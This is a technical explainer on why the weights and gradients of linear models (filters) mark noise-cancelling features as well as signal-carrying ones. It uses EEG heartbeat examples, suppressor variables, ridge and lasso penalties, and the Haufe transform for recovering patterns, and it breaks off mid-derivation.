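# Filters and patterns: why the gradient of a linear model marks noise cancellation as well as signal

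## Linear models, their weights and their gradients

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adding up the products. Statisticians use such models to estimate prices and medical risks, and neuroscientists use them to read brain recordings. A deep neural network consists largely of the same weighted sums, with simple nonlinear steps in between. A large weight does not always mean that an input is closely related to the predicted quantity, even in the best possible model, although people tend to rank inputs this way because each has exactly one weight. Researchers in brain imaging explained in detail around 2013 why weights can mislead in this way, and others later extended the argument to networks that classify images.

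In symbols, a linear model is

y = w·x + b

where x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the inputs, or features, w = (w₁, …, wₙ) lists the weights, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and summing: w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. To turn the model into a classifier, one compares y with a threshold and answers "yes" above it and "no" below.

The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope gives the rate at which y changes when that feature changes and all the others stay put. For a linear model one line suffices:

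∂y/∂xᵢ = ∂(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)/∂xᵢ = wᵢ

The gradient is therefore the weight vector w, which does not depend on x, so it is the same for every input. In the model y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, for example, raising x₁ by one unit adds 3 to the output whatever the starting values of x₁ and x₂. Anything true of a linear model's weights is also true of its gradient.

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. A length in millimetres needs a weight a thousand times smaller than the same length in metres, so comparing weights makes sense only after putting the features on a common scale.

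### Features alone and features together

The best weights depend on how the features vary with the target and with one another. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. Each observation contributes the product of the first quantity's deviation from its average and the second quantity's deviation from its own average. The covariance is the sum of these products divided by the number of observations minus one. It is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together and low together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

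NIST's *Mean Vector and Covariance Matrix*, a tutorial from the US standards institute, has a small example with five objects. Their lengths are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.1, and their widths 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The averages are 4.10 and 2.08. The first object falls short of the average length by 0.10 and of the average width by 0.08, which makes a product of 0.008. The five products add up to 0.030, and division by four gives a covariance of 0.0075. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, a measure of spread. A covariance matrix collects all these numbers in a table, with the variances on the diagonal:

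| | Length | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.025 | 0.0075 |
| Width | 0.0075 | 0.0070 |

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. It has no units and lies between −1 and 1. Here it is about 0.57.

One can compute the same number for a feature and the target. If it is not zero, the feature alone helps to predict the target. Relating each feature to the target separately is called a mass-univariate analysis.

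A feature can also be useful only in combination with others. Suppose a vet weighs a restless dog by having its owner step on the scale with the dog and then without it. If owners' weights are unrelated to their dogs' weights, a mass-univariate analysis would discard the owner's weight, even though the vet needs to subtract it from the combined weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but it improves the prediction by letting the model remove noise from other features.

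*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) shows the same situation in a scatter plot. Two classes of points form two slanting clouds whose centres differ on the first variable but not on the second. The second variable alone cannot separate the classes, but both variables together separate them better than the first alone. Because the clouds slant, a point's position on the second variable indicates how far random scatter has moved it along the first, and a slanting boundary can correct for that. The paper also describes a case in which each variable is useless alone but the two together separate the classes perfectly. In that case, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no linear model can separate them.

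### A brain response and a heartbeat

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The heart produces voltages too, and some of them spread up to the same electrodes. *Exploring EEG and ECG in Music Listening*, a review from 2026, lists this "cardiac field artifact" among the ways in which the heart contaminates EEG recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, built their simplest example on it. One electrode picks up a brain response s, which depends on what the experimenter is showing the person, together with a heartbeat d. Another electrode picks up only the heartbeat:

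x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The brain response is the signal, the part of the data that varies with the target. The heartbeat is a distractor, meaning structured activity that is unrelated to the target but overlaps with the signal at the first electrode. Unlike the faint hiss that each electrode produces independently, the heartbeat reaches both electrodes at once and makes their readings rise and fall together. If the brain response s has a variance of 1, the heartbeat d has a variance of 4 and the two are independent, then the electrodes have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4, all of it from the heartbeat. The first electrode's covariance with the brain response is 1, and the second's is 0.

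There are two directions in which to model such a recording. A forward model expresses the data as a function of the underlying quantity:

x = a·s + noise

Here a is the pattern. It has one number per electrode, which gives the strength and sign of the brain response at that electrode. In the example, a = (1, 0). An entry of −0.5 would mean the electrode picks up the response at half strength and with its sign flipped. The heartbeat is part of the noise term, although it has its own pattern, (1, 1).

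A backward model runs from the data to an estimate of the underlying quantity, which the hat on the s marks:

ŝ = w·x

Here w is the filter, the weight vector of a linear model. Haufe and colleagues say that it should amplify the signal and suppress everything else. Its weights therefore depend on the distractor as well as the signal, and an electrode that records no brain response can have a large weight. For linear models, a formula recovers the pattern from the filter and the covariances of the data.

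Neuroscientists often call forward models of a known target "encoding" models and their backward counterparts "decoding" models, or decoders. Classifiers are backward models, whether they work on voltages or photographs. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses the same vocabulary for image-classifying networks. In that setting, the signal might be whatever in the pixels varies with the presence of a cat, and the distractor is the other structure in the picture.

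A filter and a pattern for the same recording have the same number of entries, and both can be plotted on the same drawing of a head. A viewer cannot tell from the plot's appearance which of the two it shows.

### Weight maps of the brain

A typical decoding study uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The experimenter records many trials under known conditions, such as a person looking at cats or at dogs. A linear classifier receives the voxel readings from each trial, and training sets its weights so that it names the right condition as often as possible. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that if the classifier does reliably better than chance on trials not used in training, the brain region must contain information about the condition.

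That shows whether the information is present, but researchers usually also want to know where it is. The weights appear to show this, since each voxel has one. Colouring each voxel by its weight produces a weight map. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review from 2012, describes a weight as the "relative contribution of the feature" to successful classification. *Emotion regulation in bipolar disorder type-I*, an fMRI study from 2023, looked for the regions that contributed most by picking out clusters among the top 5 percent of positive and negative weights. It also cautioned that a high weight at a voxel does not directly mean greater activity there in one group than in another.

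*Optimal location for gesture decoding in the sensorimotor cortex* (Kromm, Branco and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of this practice. The researchers wanted to know where surgeons should place electrodes for implants that restore communication to paralysed people. Ten volunteers made 20 hand gestures in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers put all voxels on a common scale and trained a linear classifier for each of the 190 pairs of gestures. They then averaged the absolute weights into one score per voxel and mapped the scores onto the surface of the cortex. The highest scores were in the hand region, and they concluded that this area "contains the most informative features".

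Kromm and colleagues had better evidence for this conclusion than the weight map. They also ran a searchlight analysis, which trains a separate classifier at each point of the cortex on the 200 nearest voxels and records its accuracy. Accuracy peaked in the same hand region, at 19 to 32 percent, compared with 5 percent for guessing among 20 gestures. A searchlight measures how well the gestures can be decoded from one neighbourhood alone, whereas a voxel's weight depends on all the other voxels in the model.

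How much this matters depends on the use. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain-computer interface, which needs only accurate output, with a surgeon who must decide where to cut without damaging a particular brain function. A surgeon who trusted a map of classifier weights might remove tissue unrelated to that function and overlook tissue that supports it. Haufe and colleagues call the belief that large weights mark channels strongly related to the experimental condition a "widespread misconception". Practice has since changed in some of the field. MNE-Python, a package for analysing EEG and related recordings, can plot filters and patterns side by side, and Gramfort, Trachel and King, in *Linear classifier on sensor data with plot patterns and filters*, recommend the patterns for neurophysiological interpretation.

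### Gradient maps of images

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel, usually in three colour channels, and computes a score for each class. In a deep network the score is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, so there is no single weight per pixel to display. The score still has a gradient, but unlike a linear model's, it differs from one image to the next.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman displayed this gradient as an image. They began with a linear score and considered it easy to see that the size of each weight "defines the importance" of the corresponding pixel. For a deep network, they replaced the score with its best linear approximation around one particular image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes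 gradients during training, computes them all in a single pass. At each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour values, then arranged the results in the shape of the photograph. In the resulting gradient map, also known as a saliency map, the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most.

They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a competition to locate objects in photographs. They took the brightest 5 percent of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30 percent as samples of the background's, and a colour-based segmentation program then outlined the object. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner. This was a respectable result, since the winner's system was trained on marked object locations and theirs only on class labels, and it suggests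 that bright pixels fall on the object often enough to be useful. It is weak evidence about any single bright pixel, because the procedure kept only the largest connected region and discarded smaller patches.

Weight maps and gradient maps show how strongly a model's output responds to each feature, but they do not necessarily show where the data contain evidence for the target. The two are easy to confuse because the maps have the shape of the thing under study, such as a brain or a photograph, and their bright spots often fall where one would expect to find the evidence. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of background pixels that reveal the lighting of a scene. A classifier might use these pixels to correct for a dim or bright exposure and so recognise the object better. Its score would then respond to the background, even though the background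 contains no trace of the object.

What, then, may one conclude about a feature from a large weight or a large gradient?

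## Why the best weights fall on features that carry no signal

A large weight shows that a model relies on a feature, but the model may need that feature only to remove noise. In the heartbeat recording, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, subtracting the second reading from the first leaves exactly the brain response:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

The best weights are therefore w = (1, −1), equal in size although the second electrode records no brain response. Haufe and colleagues point out that two nonzero weights imply only that the signal is present in at least one of the two channels.

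More data or better training would not shrink the weight on the second electrode. If the heartbeat has four times the variance of the brain response, the correlation with the response is 0.45 for the first electrode alone and 1 for the difference between the electrodes. A gradient map of this model would mark both electrodes equally strongly.

Real electrodes also produce some hiss. Subtracting the second reading removes the heartbeat but adds the second electrode's hiss, so the best model subtracts less of that reading. If the brain response has variance 1 and the heartbeat variance 4, as before, and the hiss at each electrode has variance v, the best weights are proportional to (4 + v, −4). The second weight is 80 percent of the first in size when v = 1, and half when v = 4.

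The features can also be readings taken at different times. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that uses readings from before and after a stimulus to distinguish the brain activity it evokes from resting activity. The change between the two readings is highly informative, so both may get large weights. Someone who took the weights to show when the brain responds would wrongly conclude that it responded before the stimulus appeared.

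### Two jobs for one set of weights

A general formula covers these cases. Suppose that trials fall into two classes, such as imagined movements of the left and right hand, and that the features within each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. The classes have different means, μ₊ and μ₋, but share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the noise within a class. The pattern is the difference between the means, a = μ₊ − μ₋, which gives the change in each feature from one class to the other.

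The best classifier works out which class makes the observation x more probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Gaussian's density at x is

−½ (x − μ)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. To compare the classes, one subtracts this expression for μ₋ from the same expression for μ₊. Both contain the term −½ x·Σ⁻¹x, which cancels, and the remainder is linear in x:

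(μ₊ − μ₋)·Σ⁻¹x + constant

The weights are therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹a

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The overall scale does not matter, because one can rescale the threshold along with the weights. Statisticians call this classifier linear discriminant analysis, and least-squares regression on the class labels gives weights in the same direction.

Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes along which the noise is uncorrelated. The formula divides the signal along each axis by the noise variance along that axis. If the noise is equally strong along every axis, w points in the same direction as a. If one axis has a hundred times the noise variance of the others, the signal along it is shrunk a hundred times more, and w ends up nearly perpendicular to that axis.

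A filter has to amplify the signal by aligning with a, and suppress the noise by staying as close as possible to perpendicular to the strongest noise. Where signal and noise overlap, no direction does both perfectly, so the best filter is a compromise. Each feature has only one weight, so we cannot tell from it how much serves to amplify signal and how much to suppress noise. Haufe and colleagues add that even the sign of the weight does not show whether a channel's activity rises or falls with the experimental condition.

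### An example by hand

Haufe and colleagues' second example has two channels and two classes. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the pattern is a = (3, 0), and channel 2 has the same average in both classes. The noise covariance is

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Channel 2 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

To invert a two-by-two covariance matrix, one swaps the diagonal entries, flips the sign of the other two and divides everything by the determinant, here 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. Multiplying the result by the pattern gives

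w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3) ∝ (1, 2)

Channel 2 contains no information about the class, yet it gets twice the weight of channel 1.

One can reach the same answer without matrices. Within a class, channel 2 tends to be high when channel 1 is low. The best linear guess at the noise in channel 1 is −0.30/0.15 = −2 times the reading of channel 2. Subtracting that guess from channel 1 gives x₁ + 2x₂. The distance between the class means is still 3, because channel 2 contributes the same average to both classes, but the noise variance drops from 1.02 to

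1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum. If the classes are equally common, the share of misclassified trials falls from about 7 percent to 1 percent.

The noise in this example forms a long, thin cloud, with about twenty times as much variance along its long axis as across it. The signal lies only 17 degrees from the long axis, so a filter pointing along the signal would pick up most of the noise. The best filter lies 81 degrees from the axis. This direction avoids most of the noise, but it is only weakly aligned with the signal.

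The factor of two depends partly on the units, since channel 2 has a much smaller spread than channel 1. If we divide each channel by its standard deviation, channel 2 gets 0.43 times the weight of channel 1, which is still far from the zero that a reader of weight maps would expect. When there are only two features, on a common scale, and one is unrelated to the target, the ratio of their weights equals the size of the correlation between them, so the unrelated feature never gets the larger weight.

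That limit disappears with more features. Suppose that ten electrodes each record the brain response, the heartbeat and some hiss of their own, while a sensor on the chest records only the heartbeat. The best model averages the ten electrodes to reduce the hiss, giving each a weight of 1/10, and subtracts the whole heartbeat by giving the chest sensor a weight of −1. If the heartbeat has a variance of 4 and the brain response and the hiss each have a variance of 1, the chest sensor's weight is still about eight times as large as any other after rescaling. Ranking the sensors by the size of their weights would therefore put the chest sensor first, even though it records no brain activity.

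A feature can also carry signal and still have a small best weight. Suppose one channel records the signal with some noise, and a second records the first channel's output plus extra noise. The second channel contains the signal at full strength, but its best weight is zero because it adds no information about the signal beyond what the first provides.

### Changing the noise and changing the signal

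Kindermans and colleagues used a small model to separate the influence of the signal from that of the distractor. Their data consist of a target y that appears in the features with pattern a_s and a random distractor that appears with pattern a_d. With a_s = (1, 0) and a_d = (1, 1), this is the heartbeat example again. There is no other noise, so the best filter satisfies two conditions exactly:

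w·a_s = 1 and w·a_d = 0

The first makes the output equal to the target, and the second removes the distractor. The following cases show what happens to the weights when one pattern changes and the other stays fixed:

| Signal pattern | Distractor pattern | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
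| (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |

In the first three rows, the signal stays the same, but the weights rotate with the distractor to stay perpendicular to it. The last two rows have the same distractor as the first row but different signals, which change only the scale and sign of the weights. In the last row, the second channel records the signal positively, at half strength, but still gets a negative weight.

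Kindermans and colleagues infer that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. This is strictly true in two dimensions, where only one line is perpendicular to the distractor and the filter must lie on it whatever the signal is. With 64 features and five distractors, the directions perpendicular to all the distractors form a 59-dimensional space, and the signal determines which of them is best.

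An example with three features shows the difference. Suppose the distractor is (1, 1, 0) and each feature also has its own weak noise, equal in strength across features. For the signal (1, 0, 0), the best weights are very nearly proportional to (1, −1, 0). If the signal also appears in the third feature, making it (1, 0, 1), the weights become (1, −1, 2), so this time changing the signal rotates the filter.

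The requirement to cancel distractors applies in any number of dimensions. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gives the general model with many distractors, whose patterns may overlap with the signal's pattern and with one another. Infinitely many filters satisfy w·a = 1, and the useful ones are also perpendicular to every distractor. When there are too many distractors to cancel them all, w ∝ Σ⁻¹a gives the best compromise. With a few distractors among many features, the filter may stay fairly close to the signal's pattern, but a strong distractor that overlaps heavily with the signal can still turn it far from that pattern.

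The two directions coincide for every possible signal if and only if the noise within each class is uncorrelated across features and has the same variance in each. Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so dividing by it only changes the scale. No choice of weights can make one feature's noise cancel another's, so the best model weights each feature in proportion to its signal.

Haufe and colleagues state the condition as uncorrelated channels, without mentioning variance. Uncorrelated noise guarantees a weight of zero for any channel without signal, but the other weights can still differ from the pattern, because each is the signal strength divided by the noise variance. For example, two channels with equally strong signals and noise variances of 1 and 4 get weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Haufe and colleagues add that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

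### Suppressor variables

The heartbeat electrode and channel 2 are both suppressor variables. Each is independent of the target on its own, but not once the other channel's reading is known. In the Gaussian example, suppose that channel 1 reads 0, midway between the class means. This reading alone leaves the two classes equally likely. If the trial belongs to the positive class, the noise must have lowered channel 1 by 1.5, and noise that lowers channel 1 tends to raise channel 2. If it belongs to the negative class, the noise must have raised channel 1 by 1.5, which tends to go with a lower channel 2. Among trials with this reading, the sign of channel 2 matches the class about 96 percent of the time.

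*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes this as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, and once its value is known, evidence about one cause becomes evidence about the other. The paper's example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes. The expected reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. If the reading is 140 after a breakfast with 110 units of carbohydrate, diabetes is unlikely, because the expected reading is 129 without diabetes and 169 with it. If the reading is 140 after only 20 units, diabetes is by far the better explanation, because the expected readings are 93 and 133. A model that predicts diabetes therefore gives carbohydrates a negative weight, although breakfast neither causes nor prevents the disease in this example.

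Social scientists knew of such variables long before anyone trained a classifier on brain scans. Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, trace the idea to Mendershausen, who wrote of "clearing variates" in 1939, and to Horst, who introduced the name "suppressor variable" in 1941. Horst distinguished variables that predict the outcome from suppressors, which have a negligible correlation with the outcome but remove irrelevant variation from the predictors. He expected suppressors to generally have negative weights. They do when they rise with the noise they cancel, as the heartbeat electrode does, but channel 2 of the Gaussian example falls when the noise rises and has a positive weight.

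Horst later gave an example from pilot selection, which Kim (2019) analyses in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*. Verbal ability was almost uncorrelated with navigational skill, but it was correlated with technical ability scores, which did predict that skill. Adding verbal ability to the model improved the prediction, and its weight was negative. A plausible reason is that a written test of technical ability partly measures how well people read. The negative weight corrects for this and does not mean that good readers are poor navigators.

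Pandey and Elliott also report a case from a study of administrators' salaries at private educational institutions. Level of education correlated only 0.014 with salary, but adding it to a model with other predictors, including age, raised the share of salary variance explained from 22 to 36 percent. A mass-univariate analysis would have discarded level of education. Shieh (2006), in *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*, shows that automatic selection methods, which add or remove variables one at a time, can miss suppressors too.

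For two features, the size of the improvement follows from the correlations. Let r₁ and r₂ be the features' correlations with the target and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. After rescaling the features and the target to a variance of 1, the least-squares weights are

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

β₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If the second feature is unrelated to the target, r₂ is zero, but its weight is −r₁r₁₂/(1 − r₁₂²), which is nonzero whenever the first feature predicts the target and the two features are correlated. The model explains a share R² = r₁²/(1 − r₁₂²) of the target's variance, compared with r₁² for the first feature alone, so the suppressor raises R² more when it is more strongly correlated with the first feature.

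Two features can predict a target perfectly even when one has no correlation with it and the other almost none, as in data discussed by Hamilton (1987). The heartbeat example behaves similarly when the heartbeat is strong. If the heartbeat has 99 times the variance of the brain response, the first electrode's correlation with the response is only 0.1, but the difference between the electrodes still recovers the response exactly.

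Christensen, in *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, doubts that one can rely on such results when the features contain small errors. A near-perfect fit that depends on a tiny difference between two nearly identical features may result by chance from those errors, and new data may not reproduce it. Errors weaken the fit even when the model correctly allows for them. If each electrode in the strong-heartbeat example has hiss as strong as the brain response, the best possible correlation drops from 1 to 0.58. The weights are still almost equal in size, so one cannot detect the drop by looking at them.

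### Competing definitions

Later writers widened Horst's definition, and Martin and Haufe note that the resulting definitions partly contradict one another. In 1968 Darlington defined a suppressor as a feature with a negative weight in a model where every feature has a zero or positive correlation with the outcome. In 1974 Conger called a variable a suppressor if including it increases the weights of the other features. In 1978 Velicer proposed a criterion based on prediction. For two features, it requires R² to be greater than r₁² + r₂², so that together they explain more than the sum of what each explains alone.

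Two cases show how much the choice matters. The first is the Gaussian example, where r₁ = 0.83, r₂ = 0 and r₁₂ = −0.43. The second has r₁ = 0.5, r₂ = 0.2 and r₁₂ = 0.5, which gives weights of 0.53 and −0.07 and an R² of 0.253.

| Definition | Is channel 2 of the Gaussian example a suppressor? | Is feature 2 of the other case a suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Horst: no correlation with the target, but improves prediction | Yes | No |
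| Darlington: negative weight despite no negative correlation with the target | No | Yes |
| Conger: increases the other feature's weight | Yes | Yes |
| Velicer: R² greater than r₁² + r₂² | Yes | No |

Under Darlington's definition, whether channel 2 in the Gaussian example is a suppressor depends on a sign convention. If the experimenter swapped the channel's two wires, its readings and weight would change sign, and it would become a suppressor. In the other case, the second feature is a suppressor under two of the definitions but barely improves the prediction, raising R² only from 0.250 to 0.253.

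Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, show how the definitions relate by holding r₁ and r₂ fixed and varying r₁₂. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, list the resulting regions. For positive r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the larger, a negative r₁₂ produces "enhancement", in which R² exceeds r₁² + r₂². A small positive r₁₂ produces "redundancy", the ordinary situation in which the features partly repeat each other. An r₁₂ above r₂/r₁ produces "suppression", in which the second weight is negative, and a still higher r₁₂ produces enhancement again.

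When r₂ is zero, the middle regions disappear, so Friedman and Wall's terms always class Horst's original suppressor as "enhancement" and never as "suppression". Horst's definition is still the one that matters for reading weight maps, because it covers features that have large weights despite having no relation to the target.

### Penalties on large weights

In practice, models rarely use the plain formula. When there are many features and few trials, the estimated covariances are unreliable, and the weights can fit chance correlations in the sample. Regularisation reduces this problem by penalising large weights during training. Because it makes the weights smaller or fewer, one might hope that it also removes those on signal-free features.

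Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that sets the strength of the penalty. The formula becomes

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹a

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty has the same effect on the weights as independent noise of variance λ in every feature. In the Gaussian example the result is

w ∝ (0.15 + λ, 0.30)

The ratio of the second weight to the first is 0.30/(0.15 + λ), which falls as the penalty grows:

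| λ | w₂/w₁ | Correlation with the class label | Misclassified trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| No upper limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.83 | approaches 6.9% |

A strong ridge penalty thus moves the filter towards the pattern, but only by reducing noise cancellation. At λ = 1 the weights look much more like a map of the signal, but the classifier makes about five times as many errors as the best one. Researchers usually choose λ by testing predictions on trials left out of training. With plenty of data from these two channels, they would choose a value close to zero, where the weight on channel 2 is largest.

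Sparse penalties, such as the lasso, add up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They remove features that contribute little to the prediction, so they tend to keep a good suppressor, which contributes a lot. A penalty strong enough to remove channel 2 from the Gaussian example would leave only channel 1, with its correlation of 0.83.

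Haufe and colleagues tested both penalties in a simulation with 64 channels on a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 100 such datasets and chose the penalty strengths by testing on left-out data. With either penalty or none, the classifier put large, mostly negative weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have been significant in a statistical test.

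The penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern, raising the correlation from 0.44 without a penalty to 0.65 with the sparse penalty and 0.76 with ridge. The ordering might differ for another arrangement of signal and noise, but the weights in the upper right corner remain because the model needs them to cancel the distractor.

Penalties often help to extract the signal when data are scarce, and Haufe and colleagues do not advise against them. They object to reading a sparse filter as evidence that the signal is confined to a few places. If a hundred voxels all record the same response, a sparse filter may use only one of them. A response confined to one voxel may require weights on many others to cancel that voxel's noise. A neuroscientist who expects a task to involve only a few brain regions is assuming something about the pattern, and making the filter sparse does not build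 that assumption into the model.

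## Converting weights into a pattern

One can locate a signal from a filter's output, though not from its weights. The output is an estimate ŝ for each trial, and it is enough to check how strongly each feature rises and falls with ŝ. In the heartbeat example, the weights (1, −1) produce the brain response itself. The first electrode varies with this output and the second does not, so the pattern is (1, 0).

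Haufe and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that a backward model has one or more outputs, each with its own filter, and that the filters are the columns of a matrix W. The model is then

Wᵀx = ŝ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ŝ lists the outputs. To keep the formulas short, shift every feature so that its average is zero. The aim is to find a forward model of the same data,

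x = Aŝ + ε

in which each column of A is the pattern of one output. Haufe and colleagues require the noise ε to be uncorrelated with all the outputs, so that everything in the data that varies linearly with ŝ ends up in the term Aŝ. Exactly one forward model meets this requirement, and its patterns are

A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹

where Σx is the covariance matrix of the features and Σŝ that of the outputs.

To prove this, multiply both sides of the forward model by ŝᵀ and average over all observations, which E[·] denotes:

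E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ] = AΣŝ

The term E[εŝᵀ] is zero because ε and ŝ are uncorrelated. Since ŝᵀ = xᵀW, the left-hand side also equals

E[xŝᵀ] = E[xxᵀ]W = ΣxW

Therefore AΣŝ = ΣxW, and multiplying by Σŝ⁻¹ gives the formula. The inverse exists as long as no output is a weighted sum of the others. Conversely, if we define A by the formula and call the remainder ε, then E[εŝᵀ] = ΣxW − AΣŝ = 0. A forward model of the required kind therefore always exists.

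With a single output, the formula reduces to

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

Each entry is the slope of the best straight line for predicting that feature from the output. Dividing by Var(ŝ) changes only the overall scale, so the shape of the map depends only on the covariances. Haufe and colleagues credit Hyvärinen and others with pointing out this relationship in 2009, in work on images. Many neuroimagers now call the conversion the "Haufe transform". PennLINC's *Haufe transforms*, a neuroimaging group's guide to the method, recommends computing the covariance between each feature and the model's prediction, then normalising by the actual target.

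The theorem describes the model's output, which may differ from the signal that the researcher hoped to extract. Multiplying the formula by Wᵀ gives WᵀA = I, because WᵀΣxW is the covariance matrix of the outputs. It follows that

Wᵀε = Wᵀx − WᵀAŝ = ŝ − ŝ = 0

so the filters remove ε completely. Any heartbeat or hiss that does get through a filter counts as part of ŝ, and the pattern includes it.

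### The Gaussian example again

In the two-channel Gaussian example, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). If the classes are equally common, their means of 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 add 1.5² = 2.25 to that channel's noise variance of 1.02 and leave the other covariances unchanged. The covariance matrix of all the data is therefore

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3.27 | −0.30 |
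| Channel 2 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

Multiplying it by the weights gives

(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is a = (1, 0), with a zero for channel 2 in place of the weight of 2. The output differs by 3 between the class means, and multiplying the pattern by 3 gives (3, 0), the difference between the means that generated the data.

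For this filter, the within-class covariance would have given the same direction, since multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0). The filter is Σ⁻¹a up to scale, so multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse. In other cases the within-class covariance can fail completely. Suppose the brain response in the heartbeat example is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Within a class only the heartbeat varies, so every entry of the within-class matrix is 4, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0). This happens because the matrix leaves out the variation between the classes, which is the signal. It is easy to use the wrong matrix, because Haufe and colleagues write Σx for the covariance of all the data in their theorem but for the covariance shared by the classes in an appendix on linear discriminant analysis.

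### Models with several outputs

Some methods extract as many outputs as there are features. Independent component analysis, for example, splits a recording into components that are as statistically independent of one another as possible, often one for each channel. W is then square and invertible, and one can solve Wᵀx = ŝ for the data directly:

x = W⁻ᵀŝ

Here W⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Wᵀ, and its columns are the patterns. No noise term remains, because the outputs together contain everything in the data. In the heartbeat example, one could extract the brain response as ŝ₁ = x₁ − x₂ and the heartbeat as ŝ₂ = x₂. Solving for the electrode readings gives x₁ = ŝ₁ + ŝ₂ and x₂ = ŝ₂, so the patterns are (1, 0) for the brain response and (1, 1) for the heartbeat.

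When outputs are correlated, the pattern of each one depends on the others. Suppose that the model extracts the brain response as before, but its other output is the raw reading of the first electrode. Then x₁ = ŝ₂ and x₂ = ŝ₂ − ŝ₁, so the pattern of the brain response becomes (0, −1), which places the response at the electrode that does not record it. This happens because Σŝ⁻¹ corrects each pattern for the other outputs, so an entry gives the change in a feature when one output rises and the others are held fixed. If the first electrode's reading is fixed, a stronger brain response must be accompanied by a weaker heartbeat. The covariances of the electrodes with the brain response alone are still (1, 0). Many methods avoid this problem by producing uncorrelated outputs.

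With fewer outputs than features, W is not square and has no inverse. Software packages include a substitute, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, but Haufe and colleagues warn that it does not generally give the patterns. For a single filter the pseudoinverse is w/(w·w), which is the filter rescaled. In the Gaussian example it is (0.2, 0.4), again with the larger entry on the channel that has no signal. Infinitely many vectors satisfy w·a = 1. The pseudoinverse is the shortest of them and does not depend on the data, whereas the pattern given by the theorem is the one that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the output.

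The pseudoinverse gives the right patterns when the filters are combinations of principal components (the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary most) and there are as many filters as components. Haufe and colleagues' simulation of independent component analysis met this condition, since it computed ten outputs from the ten largest principal components of 64 channels. A researcher who tested the pseudoinverse only in such a case might wrongly trust it elsewhere.

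### Regressing the data on the output

One can also obtain a pattern by ordinary regression, with the model's output as the predictor and the features as the quantities to predict. For one output, the task is to choose a so that a·ŝ comes as close as possible to the data, in the sense of minimising

Σₙ |x(n) − a ŝ(n)|²

where n numbers the observations. Setting the derivative with respect to each aᵢ to zero gives

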